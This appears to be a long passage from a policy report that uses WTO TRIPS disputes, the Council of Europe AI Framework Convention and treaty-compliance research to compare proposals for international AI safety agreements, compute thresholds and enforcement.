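The arbitrators concluded that a WTO member must meet the TRIPS standard at home "without frustrating the functioning of the systems of protection and enforcement" in other members' territories. They said this followed from the existing duty and did not add a new one. They also agreed with China that TRIPS does not create a supranational system for enforcing patents.

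What counts as frustration depends on the treaty article and the facts. The arbitrators noted that Chinese courts weighed five factors before issuing an order, including the harm to each side and the public interest, but none concerned the owner's ability to use patents that other countries had granted. The courts could also back their orders with daily fines, which no Chinese court had imposed before. The arbitrators made no findings on the five individual orders.

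### What China changed

China's Supreme People's Court formally withdrew the policy in a notice dated 23 September 2025, about two months after the award and three years and seven months after the complaint. The qualification quoted in the title of ip fray's *China withdrew antisuit policy ‘to the extent that it ever existed’* (2026) let the court do this without admitting that it had such a policy. The article finds it unclear whether Chinese courts will stop issuing antisuit injunctions.

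EU Reporter's *Following WTO ruling favourable to EU, China announces withdrawal of its anti-suit* (2026) includes a European Commission statement that people outside China can now read the notice online, after some technical problems. The Commission says it will keep monitoring Chinese courts because the policy was never written down.

*China's ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026), a post on the legal blog China IPR, is more sceptical. It reports no known new orders in standard-essential patent cases since the award, but says that a search of the court's own websites in April 2026 did not find the notice. Official Chinese publications still explained how to obtain such an order and celebrated earlier ones. Courts seem to have stopped issuing these orders, but they could resume without a change in the law.

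China may also be keeping its options open because European courts now issue related orders. In 2025 a German division of the Unified Patent Court, which serves many EU countries, ordered Amazon not to interfere with a case that InterDigital had brought there. The English High Court responded with an order to protect its own proceedings. Wolters Kluwer's *The WTO arbitration decision against China* (2025) suggests that the award might also prevent German, British and American courts from issuing anti-suit injunctions. The award binds only China and the EU, but another complainant could use the same argument.

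### Who may set a worldwide royalty?

The EU has since brought a second case, about the worldwide licences. Chinese courts claim the power to set binding royalties for all of a company's standard-essential patents, including patents granted outside China, even if one side objects. The EU (2026) had to request a panel twice because a defendant can block the first request, and WTO members created the panel on 19 March 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *Questions for DG Trade as DS632 heads to a WTO Panel* quotes the EU's complaint that Chinese courts interfere "with the competence of EU courts for European patent issues".

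The EU's claim against China's worldwide royalty rulings looks harder to win than its claim against anti-suit injunctions. An anti-suit injunction punishes a patent owner for going to a foreign court, while a royalty ruling may leave that court open but with little to decide. English courts also set worldwide royalties, so an EU victory could affect Britain, which has joined the case as a third party. If the panel finds a breach, the duty not to frustrate other countries' systems will cover rulings that make foreign law less useful, as well as orders that stop people from relying on it.

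### Did the arbitrators invent a duty?

Critics of the award, especially those who defend developing countries' freedom to set their own policies, think the panel was right. They argue that Article 1.1 concerns what each country does within its own legal system, and that China's orders were addressed to companies and did not stop any government from providing courts and patents. In their view, the arbitrators turned a rule about national implementation into one with effects across borders, which no government had negotiated, and gave WTO judges power to review how national courts manage their cases.

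The critics also worry about medicines. Some countries base their drug price caps on what other countries pay, so a low price in one country can reduce a company's income in another. A patent owner might then argue that the first country's price cap frustrates its rights in the second, although TRIPS lets governments control prices.

Miyaoka defends the arbitrators' reading. He argues that if every member must put the agreement into effect, it is not necessarily unreasonable to infer that none may actively obstruct the others. China IPR's *The WTO’s Arbitral Decision on Chinese SEP Practices in DS 611* (2025) is also broadly favourable, but the blog criticises the arbitrators for going too far on publication, because a provincial court's decision does not bind other Chinese courts.

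The example of drug prices does not show that the award was wrong, because a price cap does not fine a company for suing in another country, and the arbitrators tied their finding to orders that did. The critics have a better point about the word "frustrate", which is open to interpretation and is not in Article 1.1. Governments cannot easily predict which measures a later panel would rule against, and the United States will probably see the award as more evidence that trade judges create obligations. The arbitrators reached a sensible result, but the duty would be more secure if governments had written it into the treaty.

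### AI services sold across borders

A developer can train a model in one country, run it on computers in a second and sell access to customers in a third. A duty to regulate at home would therefore do little good if the home country could stop the others from regulating as well. On the arbitrators' reasoning, some kinds of obstruction would clearly breach such a treaty and others would not:

| What the home country does | Would it frustrate another party's rules? |
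|---|---|
| Fines a developer for giving its test results to a foreign regulator that requires them | Probably yes: the closest parallel to the Chinese orders |
| Orders a developer to keep serving customers in a country that has suspended the model | Probably yes |
| Declares that its own safety approval is valid worldwide | Unclear: similar to the royalty dispute |
| Sets no rule on exported services, but lets other countries impose theirs | Probably no: the home country obstructs nothing, though it may breach its own minimum duties |

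The last case would leave a gap. If a country tested models sold to its own citizens but let developers offer untested ones abroad, the importing country could ban the untested models but might struggle to enforce the ban over the internet. The duty not to frustrate other systems would not fill this gap by itself, so drafters would need to say that the minimum standard covers every model developed in a country, wherever the customers are.

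A country with light rules might also invoke the duty against a stricter one, arguing that demands for further tests frustrate its system for approving models. That argument should fail under a minimum-standard treaty, because parties may always set stricter rules, but the treaty should say so explicitly. A clause could forbid parties to punish a developer for complying with another party's testing, reporting or inspection rules. Governments would probably want an exception for secret information, like the one in TRIPS.

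### Complaints without a breach

The MPIA's members celebrated its growth on 28 March 2026. The ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended the next day without renewing a bar on "non-violation" complaints under TRIPS, so the bar lapsed.

Usually a complaining government has to show that another government has broken a rule. In a non-violation complaint, it argues instead that the other government has kept the rules but taken away a benefit the agreement was supposed to bring. The idea comes from tariff deals. If a country promises to charge no tariff on imported fertiliser and then starts subsidising its own producers heavily, foreign exporters may gain nothing from the promise, even if the subsidy is legal.

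For its first five years, TRIPS barred complaints that alleged no breach of the treaty, and members then repeatedly extended the bar. The United States and Switzerland have wanted to allow these complaints, while many developing countries have opposed them. Opponents fear that a government could use them to attack price controls or compulsory licences that TRIPS permits. They also see the award in the China case as a way to admit similar claims under another name, because it relies on a policy's effects abroad. The comparison is only partly fair, because the arbitrators did find a breach of specific TRIPS articles.

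It is unclear whether complaints can begin now. Article 64 of TRIPS required members to agree on the scope and procedures for complaints, but they never did. Opponents can argue that complaints must wait for that agreement, while supporters can answer that the bar was temporary and has ended. Members have not settled the matter since. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a two-day meeting in October 2026 produced no concrete decisions on reform or anything else.

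The remedy is also weaker than for a breach. A government that loses a non-violation case does not have to withdraw its measure, and the panel can only recommend an adjustment that satisfies both sides, such as compensation.

An AI treaty might still benefit from something similar. A government could pass every testing law the treaty required, then protect its developers from all liability for accidents, leaving them little reason to act on the results. It would break no rule, but the other parties would lose much of the safety they had bargained for. However, almost any national policy affects how careful developers are, and governments might refuse to sign a treaty that exposed all of those policies to complaint. Drafters could limit such complaints to a few listed measures, including liability protection.

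### Deals without a neutral panel

The United States has shown little interest in repairing the WTO's dispute system. In his statement at Yaoundé, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, did not mention restoring it and emphasised agreements between two countries or among small groups, according to *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*.

The American deal with Malaysia, signed in October 2025, is one of these. Like the Phase One agreement with China, it leaves enforcement to each party. Malaysia buys too little from the United States for Malaysian tariffs to be an effective threat.

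Such deals can enforce a minimum standard faster than the WTO, but mostly against the weaker party. Malaysia hosts many of the data centres that run AI systems. Under a bilateral AI safety deal of this type, the United States could press Malaysia to improve security at those data centres within weeks. If an American developer skipped its tests, Malaysia could complain to Washington but could not ask a neutral body for a ruling. In a WTO dispute with China or the EU, however, Malaysia can obtain a binding ruling that the other side cannot block, because all three belong to the MPIA.

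## The first AI treaty and proposals for AI minimum standards

Governments have negotiated one binding treaty on AI so far. The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU and best known for its human rights court, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Framework Convention on AI (Council of Europe, 2024) resembles TRIPS in design but leaves governments far more freedom, and no party can force another to appear before a tribunal. Researchers and policy groups have proposed stricter arrangements, several of which borrow from trade, aviation or banking.

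### A minimum standard with soft edges

Under Article 1.2 of the Framework Convention, each party must adopt or maintain "legislative, administrative or other measures to give effect to" the treaty. TRIPS also uses "give effect", and arbitrators derived from that phrase China's duty not to obstruct other countries' patent systems. Article 22 of the Convention lets any party grant wider protection, so the treaty sets a minimum standard.

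The treaty's duties are loose. Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must "require, where appropriate, testing" before a system's first use and after significant changes. A government that required no tests could argue that none were appropriate. In the piracy case against China, a panel defined "commercial scale" by reference to ordinary trade in a given product, but nobody has a similar role under this treaty.

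The treaty's focus on rights is another limit. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) notes that the treaty does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. A model that helped someone build a biological weapon would threaten the right to life, so Article 16 might cover it. But the treaty has no specific duty to test for dangerous capabilities, protect models from theft or report serious incidents. Parties exchange information about risks "as appropriate".

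The Convention is stricter than TRIPS about funding enforcement. TRIPS lets each member decide its own enforcement budget, but Article 26 of the Convention requires every party to have an independent oversight body with "the necessary powers, expertise and resources". A country that passed a testing law but gave its regulator no staff would breach the Convention.

### How to cover private companies

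The whole treaty applies to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, Article 3.1(b) requires a party only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, each party must declare how it will do this. It can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it may change its declaration at any time. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links the treaty's treatment of public and private actors to its origins in the Council of Europe.

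Private companies build most of the leading models, so this choice largely determines whether the treaty reaches them. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government record of the treaty, lists three declarations:

- Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies.
- The EU will do the same through its AI Act, for companies that sell, provide or use AI systems in the EU.
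- Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which it does not describe.

Other governments can read the AI Act and judge whether it is adequate, but either a strict licensing law or a voluntary code of conduct would satisfy Ukraine's declaration. Even the EU's promise doesn't seem to cover a developer that trained a model in Europe and offered it only to customers elsewhere. The treaty stops a party from using this choice to reduce its existing human rights obligations, but those obligations rarely cover software testing.

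### Security, defence and unreleased models

Article 3.2 does not require a party to apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and Article 3.4 excludes national defence. Unlike the security exception in TRIPS, neither clause requires a war, an international emergency or a link to military supplies. Article 3.2 adds an understanding that security activities will comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. This understanding might restrain a government that used AI to spy on its opponents, but it is unlikely to require an intelligence agency to test a model for dangerous behaviour.

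Article 3.3 could matter just as much for AI safety. It excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exclusion makes sense for a university laboratory, but thieves could steal a model before its release, or the model could do harm during a test. It is also unclear whether a company that uses a model only internally has made it "available for use".

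A federal country can reduce its obligations further by making the only reservation the treaty allows. Its central government must still apply the treaty, but on matters its constitution gives to the states, it need only inform the states of the relevant provisions and encourage them to act. The United States could use this reservation.

### Reports in place of rulings

Each party must report on what it has done to carry out the treaty, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all member governments. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty and help parties settle disputes amicably. Under Article 29, governments that disagree must seek a settlement through negotiation "or any other peaceful means of their choice". The treaty does not provide for dispute panels, compensation or retaliation, and a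 party can leave with little more than three months' notice.

Reporting might still embarrass a government into acting, especially if campaigners use the reports. But the WTO's experience is discouraging, since the United States has filed well over 200 status reports on its music exemption without changing the law.

A stronger defence of the Convention is that its mild terms attracted signatures from the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, and governments can build on it. The preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues, so a group of parties could add a stricter one on the most capable models. It would probably have to be a separate agreement rather than an amendment, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

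### One ratification in two years

The Convention had 21 signatories by October 2026, according to Overheid.nl. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) describes a September conference where participants were still discussing Switzerland's path to ratification.

The treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification does not count towards those three because the EU is not a member state. If four more signatories ratified in December 2026, including three member states, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027. Ratification by Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay would be enough, so the treaty could enter into force without covering many leading developers.

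China has not signed the treaty. It took no part in drafting it, so it could join only by invitation after the treaty enters into force, and every existing party would have to consent.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a much stronger penalty than any in the Convention. States would set up an International AI Organization to check whether each country regulates its most capable civilian AI properly. The models are the bodies that oversee national rules on aviation, shipping and money laundering. The system would work like this:

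1. Governments agree on minimum standards for regulating models that could endanger public safety.
2. The organisation certifies countries that meet the standards. It does not license individual developers.
3. National regulators deal with the developers. A country without the necessary experts can ask the organisation to monitor companies for it.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting AI chips to them.
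5. After a transition period, a country may have to include these bans in its own law to keep its certificate.

The last step addresses a familiar weakness of trade disputes. A government that wins at the WTO must still decide whether retaliation is worthwhile, and the EU never retaliated over the music exemption. Under the certification proposal, a government that kept trading with an offender would risk its own certificate. Trager and colleagues point out that governments would then need to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, which is the reverse of the usual problem.

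The import ban would be hard to enforce. A car might contain software that engineers wrote with an uncertified country's AI model, and a customs officer could not tell. Restrictions on AI services and chips would be easier to enforce, but American companies design most of the leading chips, so losing access to them would hurt nearly every country except the United States. An uncertified WTO member could also challenge the bans as discrimination, and the countries imposing them would need a valid exception.

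Certification is also less targeted than the labour mechanism for Mexican factories. Withdrawing a country's certificate would punish its whole economy for weak regulation of perhaps one or two developers. The organisation might hesitate to do that to a large economy, just as governments have often hesitated to retaliate against one.

### A treaty that could pause development

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty that would cover any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers would need audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

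Unlike most WTO retaliation, a pause would fall on the developer concerned, and it could come before anyone suffered harm. It is harder to decide who should have the final say when the network wants to pause a company that the company's home government considers vital. If the home country's institute could refuse, the treaty would be only as strict as each government wanted. Letting the network overrule the institute would mean governments giving up more control than TRIPS requires.

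The tests are not yet reliable enough to settle such a dispute. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by the British institute that evaluations could not certify a system as "safe". Small changes in a question's wording can alter the results considerably, and the results can be hard to interpret. Luca Righetti, whose work they discuss, argues that a model that cannot answer difficult biology questions is probably harmless in that field, but that one that can answer them would not necessarily help a beginner make a weapon. He suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether beginners with AI help can do the work.

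Because the evidence is so uncertain, who bears the burden of proof could decide most cases. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have written several proposals for AI treaties, want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety" instead. The American defeat over Chinese piracy thresholds favours their approach. But their rule would also stop some safe models, because it can be very hard for a developer to prove that nothing will go wrong.

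### A narrow core, modelled on banking

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) argues that governments fail to agree because they try to regulate AI as a whole. He divides the subject into three layers. A binding treaty would cover only the gravest cross-border risks: loss of control over the most advanced systems, and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on test methods, documentation and formats for reporting incidents. Each country would decide everything else for itself, including rules on content, data and ordinary uses of AI.

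Stauffacher's proposal is modelled on the reform of banking after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments kept their own banking laws but agreed on common standards for "global systemically important banks", whose failure could damage the whole financial system. These banks hold extra capital, face closer supervision and prepare plans for their own collapse. Regulators identify them by size and by features that are harder to measure, such as their connections to other banks and how easily another bank could replace them. Stauffacher would similarly identify AI systems by both computing power and demonstrated capability.

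The comparison with international banking standards is useful for deciding which companies to cover, but less so for deciding how to bind governments. National regulators agree on the standards and then put them into domestic law, but the standards are not a treaty, and no tribunal can rule against a country that fails to implement them. Bank supervisors can also draw on a long tradition of audited accounts and inspections, which AI regulators lack.

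The division between layers could also cause trouble, because Stauffacher puts common formats for incident reports in the voluntary layer, while other parties would need good reports to know whether a developer had met its binding duties. He would have a UN scientific panel review the threshold for coverage. He does not set out a penalty for breaking the rules.

Stauffacher proposes to win over reluctant governments by offering them access to the technology. He notes that 118 countries belong to none of the major AI governance initiatives, and he expects most nations to reject safety rules that seem designed to keep them behind. The treaty would therefore come with help to adapt open models, shared regional computing centres and public funding for models that anyone can use. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promised peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up weapons.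 Stauffacher concedes that many developing countries think the nuclear powers did not keep that promise, so he wants the AI benefits to arrive early and with funding.

### Borrowing the WTO's disputes

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) comes closest to recommending the WTO as a model. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation, and contributors to the paper came from Alibaba, Tencent and several Chinese research institutes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who co-wrote the certification proposal, was one of the paper's two leaders.

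The paper looks for lessons in nuclear safety, climate science, trade, public health and transport. It takes the idea of transparent, impartial and enforceable dispute settlement from the WTO, and lists TRIPS as a relevant agreement that set minimum standards. It proposes that the new system sit under the United Nations and allow for countries' different levels of development. It warns against simply copying an existing institution.

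The paper describes the WTO too favourably. It credits the WTO with efficient and fair trade and with binding arbitration, although the WTO has had no working appeals court since 2019. The paper also criticises export controls and "technological blockades" as zero-sum thinking. Export controls on chips are one of the main penalties in the certification proposal, so China might object to that part even if it accepted the standards.

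| | Minimum standard | National leeway | Who judges compliance | Penalty | Reason to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | Risk management, with testing "where appropriate" | How to cover companies; security and defence | National oversight bodies; other parties read reports | None | Mostly reputation |
| Trager and colleagues | Agreed rules for regulating the most capable civilian AI | National regulators apply the rules | An international organisation | Loss of markets and chips | Trade, shared monitoring and technology |
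| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits of models, security and governance | Methods can change with research | A network of safety institutes | A pause in development | Protection from foreign risks and from a race to cut corners |
| Stauffacher | Duties on extreme risks only | Everything else | Not specified | Not specified | Access to models and computing power |
| World Internet Conference | Widely accepted standards under the UN | Allowance for levels of development | Impartial dispute settlement | Enforceable rulings | A voice in the rules and a share of the benefits |

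Most of these incentives would appeal to countries that need foreign chips, models or markets. They offer less to the United States, which has all three at home. TRIPS had an advantage here, since the most powerful governments wanted the treaty and could offer market access in return.

### How computing thresholds work, and why they age

Most of the stricter proposals cover models based on the amount of computation used to train them. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic such as an addition. As a rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes about six FLOP per parameter (a number adjusted during training) for each word fragment in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

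Computation is a convenient measure because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and it requires specialised chips that few companies make. A regulator can also estimate it before training starts, whereas capability can't be tested until the model works. But the proposed thresholds differ enormously, as these examples show. The first three and the American order come from the review by Scholefield and colleagues.

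| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil's treaty proposal | Regulation begins |
| 10²³ | Tolga Bilge's treaty proposal | Only a joint international laboratory may develop the model; a ban applies from 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | International standards apply |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The law presumes a systemic risk |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 order, since rescinded | Developers had to report to the government |
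| 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | Stauffacher | The binding core applies if the model also shows exceptional capability |

The highest threshold is a million times the lowest. Nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, so the choice depends partly on whether it seems worse to set the threshold too low or too high. A low threshold leaves a margin for safety but burdens many harmless projects. Stauffacher chose a high one to keep the binding rules narrow enough for governments to accept.

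Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, mainly because better algorithms produce the same capability with less computation. If the computation needed halves every year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train when governments signed the treaty would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ three years later. A threshold of 10²⁶ would then no longer cover an equally capable model.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training, or let it compute for longer when answering a question. Experts disagree about whether to count this extra computation. Stauffacher adds that capable models increasingly run on smaller, scattered machines, which are harder to monitor than a few large data centres.

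Other measures also have problems. Regulators have no standard way to measure the quality of training data, and developers often cannot predict a model's capabilities before training it. Computation may therefore work best as a first filter, after which regulators could use tests to decide how strictly to treat the models it identifies.

The number also has to be easy to change. Miotti and Wasil suggest that governments review it at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study computing thresholds, say reviews might be necessary "every couple of months". A normal treaty amendment would be far too slow. The medicines amendment to TRIPS took about eleven years from the vote to entry into force. Drafters would need to let a technical body adjust the number without new ratifications, and developers would then have good reason to lobby it.

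### The case for arms control

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that national regulation under common standards is too weak for the gravest risk. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. They say that no regulator or standards body knows how to make such a system safe, so a country could apply every required test in good faith and still approve one that causes a catastrophe.

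Their agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence instead of regulating it. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring.
- AI chips beyond a small number, equal to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or about $500,000 worth in 2025, must be in monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.
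- Governments track existing chips and new production, using supply records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.
- The coalition restricts research that would make AI more capable or make cheating easier.
- Countries that refuse to cooperate face export controls and sanctions. As a last resort, coalition members could disrupt a dangerous project.

These limits are severe. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took roughly four times the computing power that the agreement would allow for new training. People could keep using existing models.

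The argument for including every country is that a single exception could defeat the purpose. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. Under TRIPS, a country with weak patents reduces other countries' income, but their patent systems still work. But if a dangerous AI system could do irreversible harm worldwide, strict rules in 165 countries would not make up for one country without them.

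Arms control would also make some breaches easier to prove. Inspectors can count chips, and a training run either exceeds a limit or does not, whereas the adequacy of a safety test is much more a matter of opinion. The research restrictions would be harder to check, because a better algorithm can exist in one person's notebook.

The usual reply is that such an agreement would be much harder to reach. Trager and colleagues expect military arms control for AI to be slow and difficult, but think states could accept civilian rules based on existing international bodies. Their system leaves inspections to national regulators, partly because governments with leading developers would worry that foreign inspectors might take secrets. Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and that the agreement would sacrifice useful technology,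 impose costs on industry and give up the American lead.

A treaty that countries will agree to is better than one they won't only if it reduces the danger in question. National testing rules could catch careless developers and known forms of misuse, which may well be the more common problems. They would protect little against a system whose dangers nobody knew how to test for. The case for arms control therefore depends on how likely such a system is, and experts disagree widely about that.

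Governments could begin some of the work without settling the disagreement. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a register of who owns specialised AI chips, with a unique identifier for each chip. A certification system could use the register to find developers above a threshold, and arms control inspectors would need something very similar.

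## The enforcement record across treaties

The AI proposals differ most in the penalty for a government that breaks its promises, which ranges from nothing to the loss of AI chips and foreign markets. Evidence on how much such penalties matter comes from counts of WTO rulings and a large review of treaty research. Governments comply with most WTO rulings, though often late. Outside trade and finance, treaties with penalties seem to work better than those without, but it is hard to tell whether the penalties are the reason.

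### Forty-five complaints in thirty years

Of the 45 TRIPS complaints that Wolters Kluwer counts, 19 concerned patents, 16 copyright and 11 trademarks, with some covering more than one subject. Only 17 led to a decision. Most of the other 28 were settled before a panel was set up or went no further than the first request for talks.

A settlement may mean the defendant gave way. The United States filed the first TRIPS complaint in February 1996, against Japan over old sound recordings, and the dispute ended within a year because Japan changed its copyright law. But Brazil kept its disputed patent clause when it settled with the United States in 2001. A complaint that lapses may have been weak, or the complaining government may have lost interest. Counting all 28 as successes would therefore overstate how well the system worked.

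One or two complaints a year among 166 members might mean that most members comply, or that governments rarely think a case is worth the trouble. That is still more than at the International Court of Justice, where no government has ever brought an intellectual property dispute.

A losing government can again block a ruling, as it could under GATT, the system before the WTO. A GATT panel's report took effect only if every member agreed, including the loser. Wolters Kluwer reports that panels issued 136 reports between 1948 and 1995 and that members adopted 96 of them, about 70 per cent. So governments often accepted defeat when they could have refused it. However, a defendant could also prevent the panel from being created, so these were disputes in which the defendant had agreed to be judged.

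### How often losing governments comply

Davey (2009), in *Compliance Problems in WTO Dispute Settlement*, gives a compliance rate of 83 per cent for the WTO's first ten years. Ten problem cases were unresolved at the time, which suggests about sixty rulings in total. He also cites a rate of 68 per cent for a sample of International Court of Justice cases, but the researchers who studied that sample used their own definition of compliance.

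Governments that lost a ruling complied on time in only about 60 per cent of cases. "On time" means within the reasonable period for changing the law, which an arbitrator sets if the two sides cannot agree. Mavroidis, Meagher and colleagues (2016) explain that arbitrators look for the shortest period in which the losing country's own legal system could make the change, so a country with a slow legislature gets more time. The years before the ruling don't count towards this period, and Davey found that panels typically overran their deadlines by many months.

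The overall rate also hides large differences in what governments did to comply, which Davey describes by type of dispute:

| Type of dispute | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary trade in goods, and TRIPS | The government withdrew the measure on time. The main exceptions were the two American TRIPS cases and European banana rules. |
| Safeguards (temporary barriers against a surge of imports) and textiles | The government withdrew the measure on time, but it had often already run for most of its planned life. |
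| Trade remedies, such as extra duties on unfairly cheap imports | In 75 per cent of cases the government modified the measure, and half the time the duty hardly changed. |
| Farming, subsidies and food safety | The government often modified the measure, and the two sides then argued about whether it had done enough. |

The problem in the safeguards cases could recur under AI rules. A government could exempt a developer from testing one model, lose the case, and withdraw the exemption by the deadline. It would count as having complied, even though the developer had replaced the model long before.

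Rich countries (the United States, the EU, Canada, Japan and Australia) complied on time in 50 per cent of their cases, while developing countries did so in more than 80 per cent. The Indian and American TRIPS cases show the same pattern on a smaller scale. This does not prove that power caused the difference, because the rich countries were often in disputes with each other over subsidies and farm products, where compliance was poor in general.

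### Did retaliation work?

By 2009 governments had retaliated in only four WTO disputes. In one, over beef, Europe kept its ban. The most informative of the other three was over an American tax break for exporters because, unlike the music exemption, it put billions of dollars at stake. The WTO allowed the EU to retaliate by about $4 billion a year. The EU started with a 5 per cent duty on a long list of American products and added one percentage point each month. Congress repealed the tax break in 2004 and removed its remaining transitional benefits in 2006. Some members cited the duties as a reason to act.

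The United States also dropped its steel safeguards in December 2003, when the EU was about to retaliate. These two cases make it less likely that the United States ignores trade rulings on principle. It seems to respond when a large economy threatens a large penalty. Davey, who is more cautious, thinks the threat played a major role in the steel case, but that it would be hard to prove retaliation was the key factor in the disputes where governments actually used it.

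He attributes the WTO's good record mainly to governments wanting the system to work. Its heaviest users are sometimes complainants and sometimes defendants, so each has a reason to obey rulings it dislikes. An AI treaty might lack this incentive if only two or three countries had leading developers, because the rest would nearly always be complainants.

Davey suggests three changes to WTO penalties. A winning government could choose regular payments instead of trade retaliation, which small countries have hardly ever used. If the loser missed its deadline, the penalty would be calculated from an earlier date, such as the day members adopted the ruling. The penalty would also rise over time. He suggests linking the payments to the size of the loser's economy to stop rich countries from buying their way out. That idea could suit AI safety well, since a fine based on national income would not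 depend on how much trade was lost because of a skipped test.

### Do treaties achieve what governments intended?

A government can obey every ruling under a treaty even if the treaty achieves nothing. *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2022), reviews studies of treaty effects. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that his team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact. Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail to be combined statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

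The team accepted a very wide range of outcomes. The plan for the review, by Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016), in *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, included changes to people's health, carbon emissions, the supply of medicines and government policies such as taxes. The main results, which Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise for policymakers, were these:

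- Trade and finance treaties had the effects that governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average.
- In those five other fields, treaties did better if they had enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.
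- Treaties negotiated by fewer countries tended to have larger effects, possibly because large groups water down the text to reach agreement.
- Effects were largest when researchers measured them from the date of signing. They were much smaller from ratification, and researchers found none from entry into force.

Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement mechanisms, according to Nautilus. This fits Davey's view that WTO members comply mostly for reasons other than retaliation. Governments may keep these treaties because exporters and banks press them to. Each country can also close its own market to a country that cheats, even if the treaty has no formal penalty.

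An AI safety treaty would have more in common with security or human rights treaties than with trade treaties, even if its drafters modelled it on TRIPS. The review is therefore evidence against the Framework Convention's reliance on reports and for proposals with penalties. It supports TRIPS itself less strongly. Poirier and Hoffman single out two trade results, that GATT reduced child labour and that it eased migration to new member countries. Neither has much to do with making governments write and enforce detailed regulations.

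### Countries choose their treaties

These results are hard to interpret, mainly because nobody can assign countries to treaties at random. Governments tend to sign treaties they already intend to follow. If countries where torture is already rare join a treaty against it, comparing them with other countries will make the treaty look effective even if it changes nothing.

Researchers disagree about how much accepting Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, which prohibits countries from restricting payments for ordinary foreign trade, changes their behavior. Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that accepting the rule made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein corrected for the fact that countries choose whether to accept it and estimated 13 points. Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*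 (2005). They changed only that correction in von Stein's model, and the estimate fell from about 16 to 13 points. They attributed most of the disagreement to other statistical choices, especially the treatment of time. When they compared countries that had accepted the rule with similar ones that had not, they found an effect close to the original estimate.

Simmons and Hopkins also point out that a treaty may both attract governments that mean to comply and make it harder for them to change their minds when circumstances become difficult. This is plausible, and an AI treaty would need to do it if a government that had signed sincerely later felt pressure to let a developer skip its tests. But experts differed by a factor of two about one treaty with a simple outcome, so an average over 53 treaties deserves a good deal of caution.

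Trends over time can also mislead. *Treaties and Human Rights* (2018) warns that ratifications of the Convention against Torture and human rights scores both follow long trends, and a careless analyst may mistake this for an effect of the treaty. Governments also don't choose enforcement mechanisms at random. They may agree to penalties mainly when they are serious about a problem, and that seriousness might explain both the penalties and the results.

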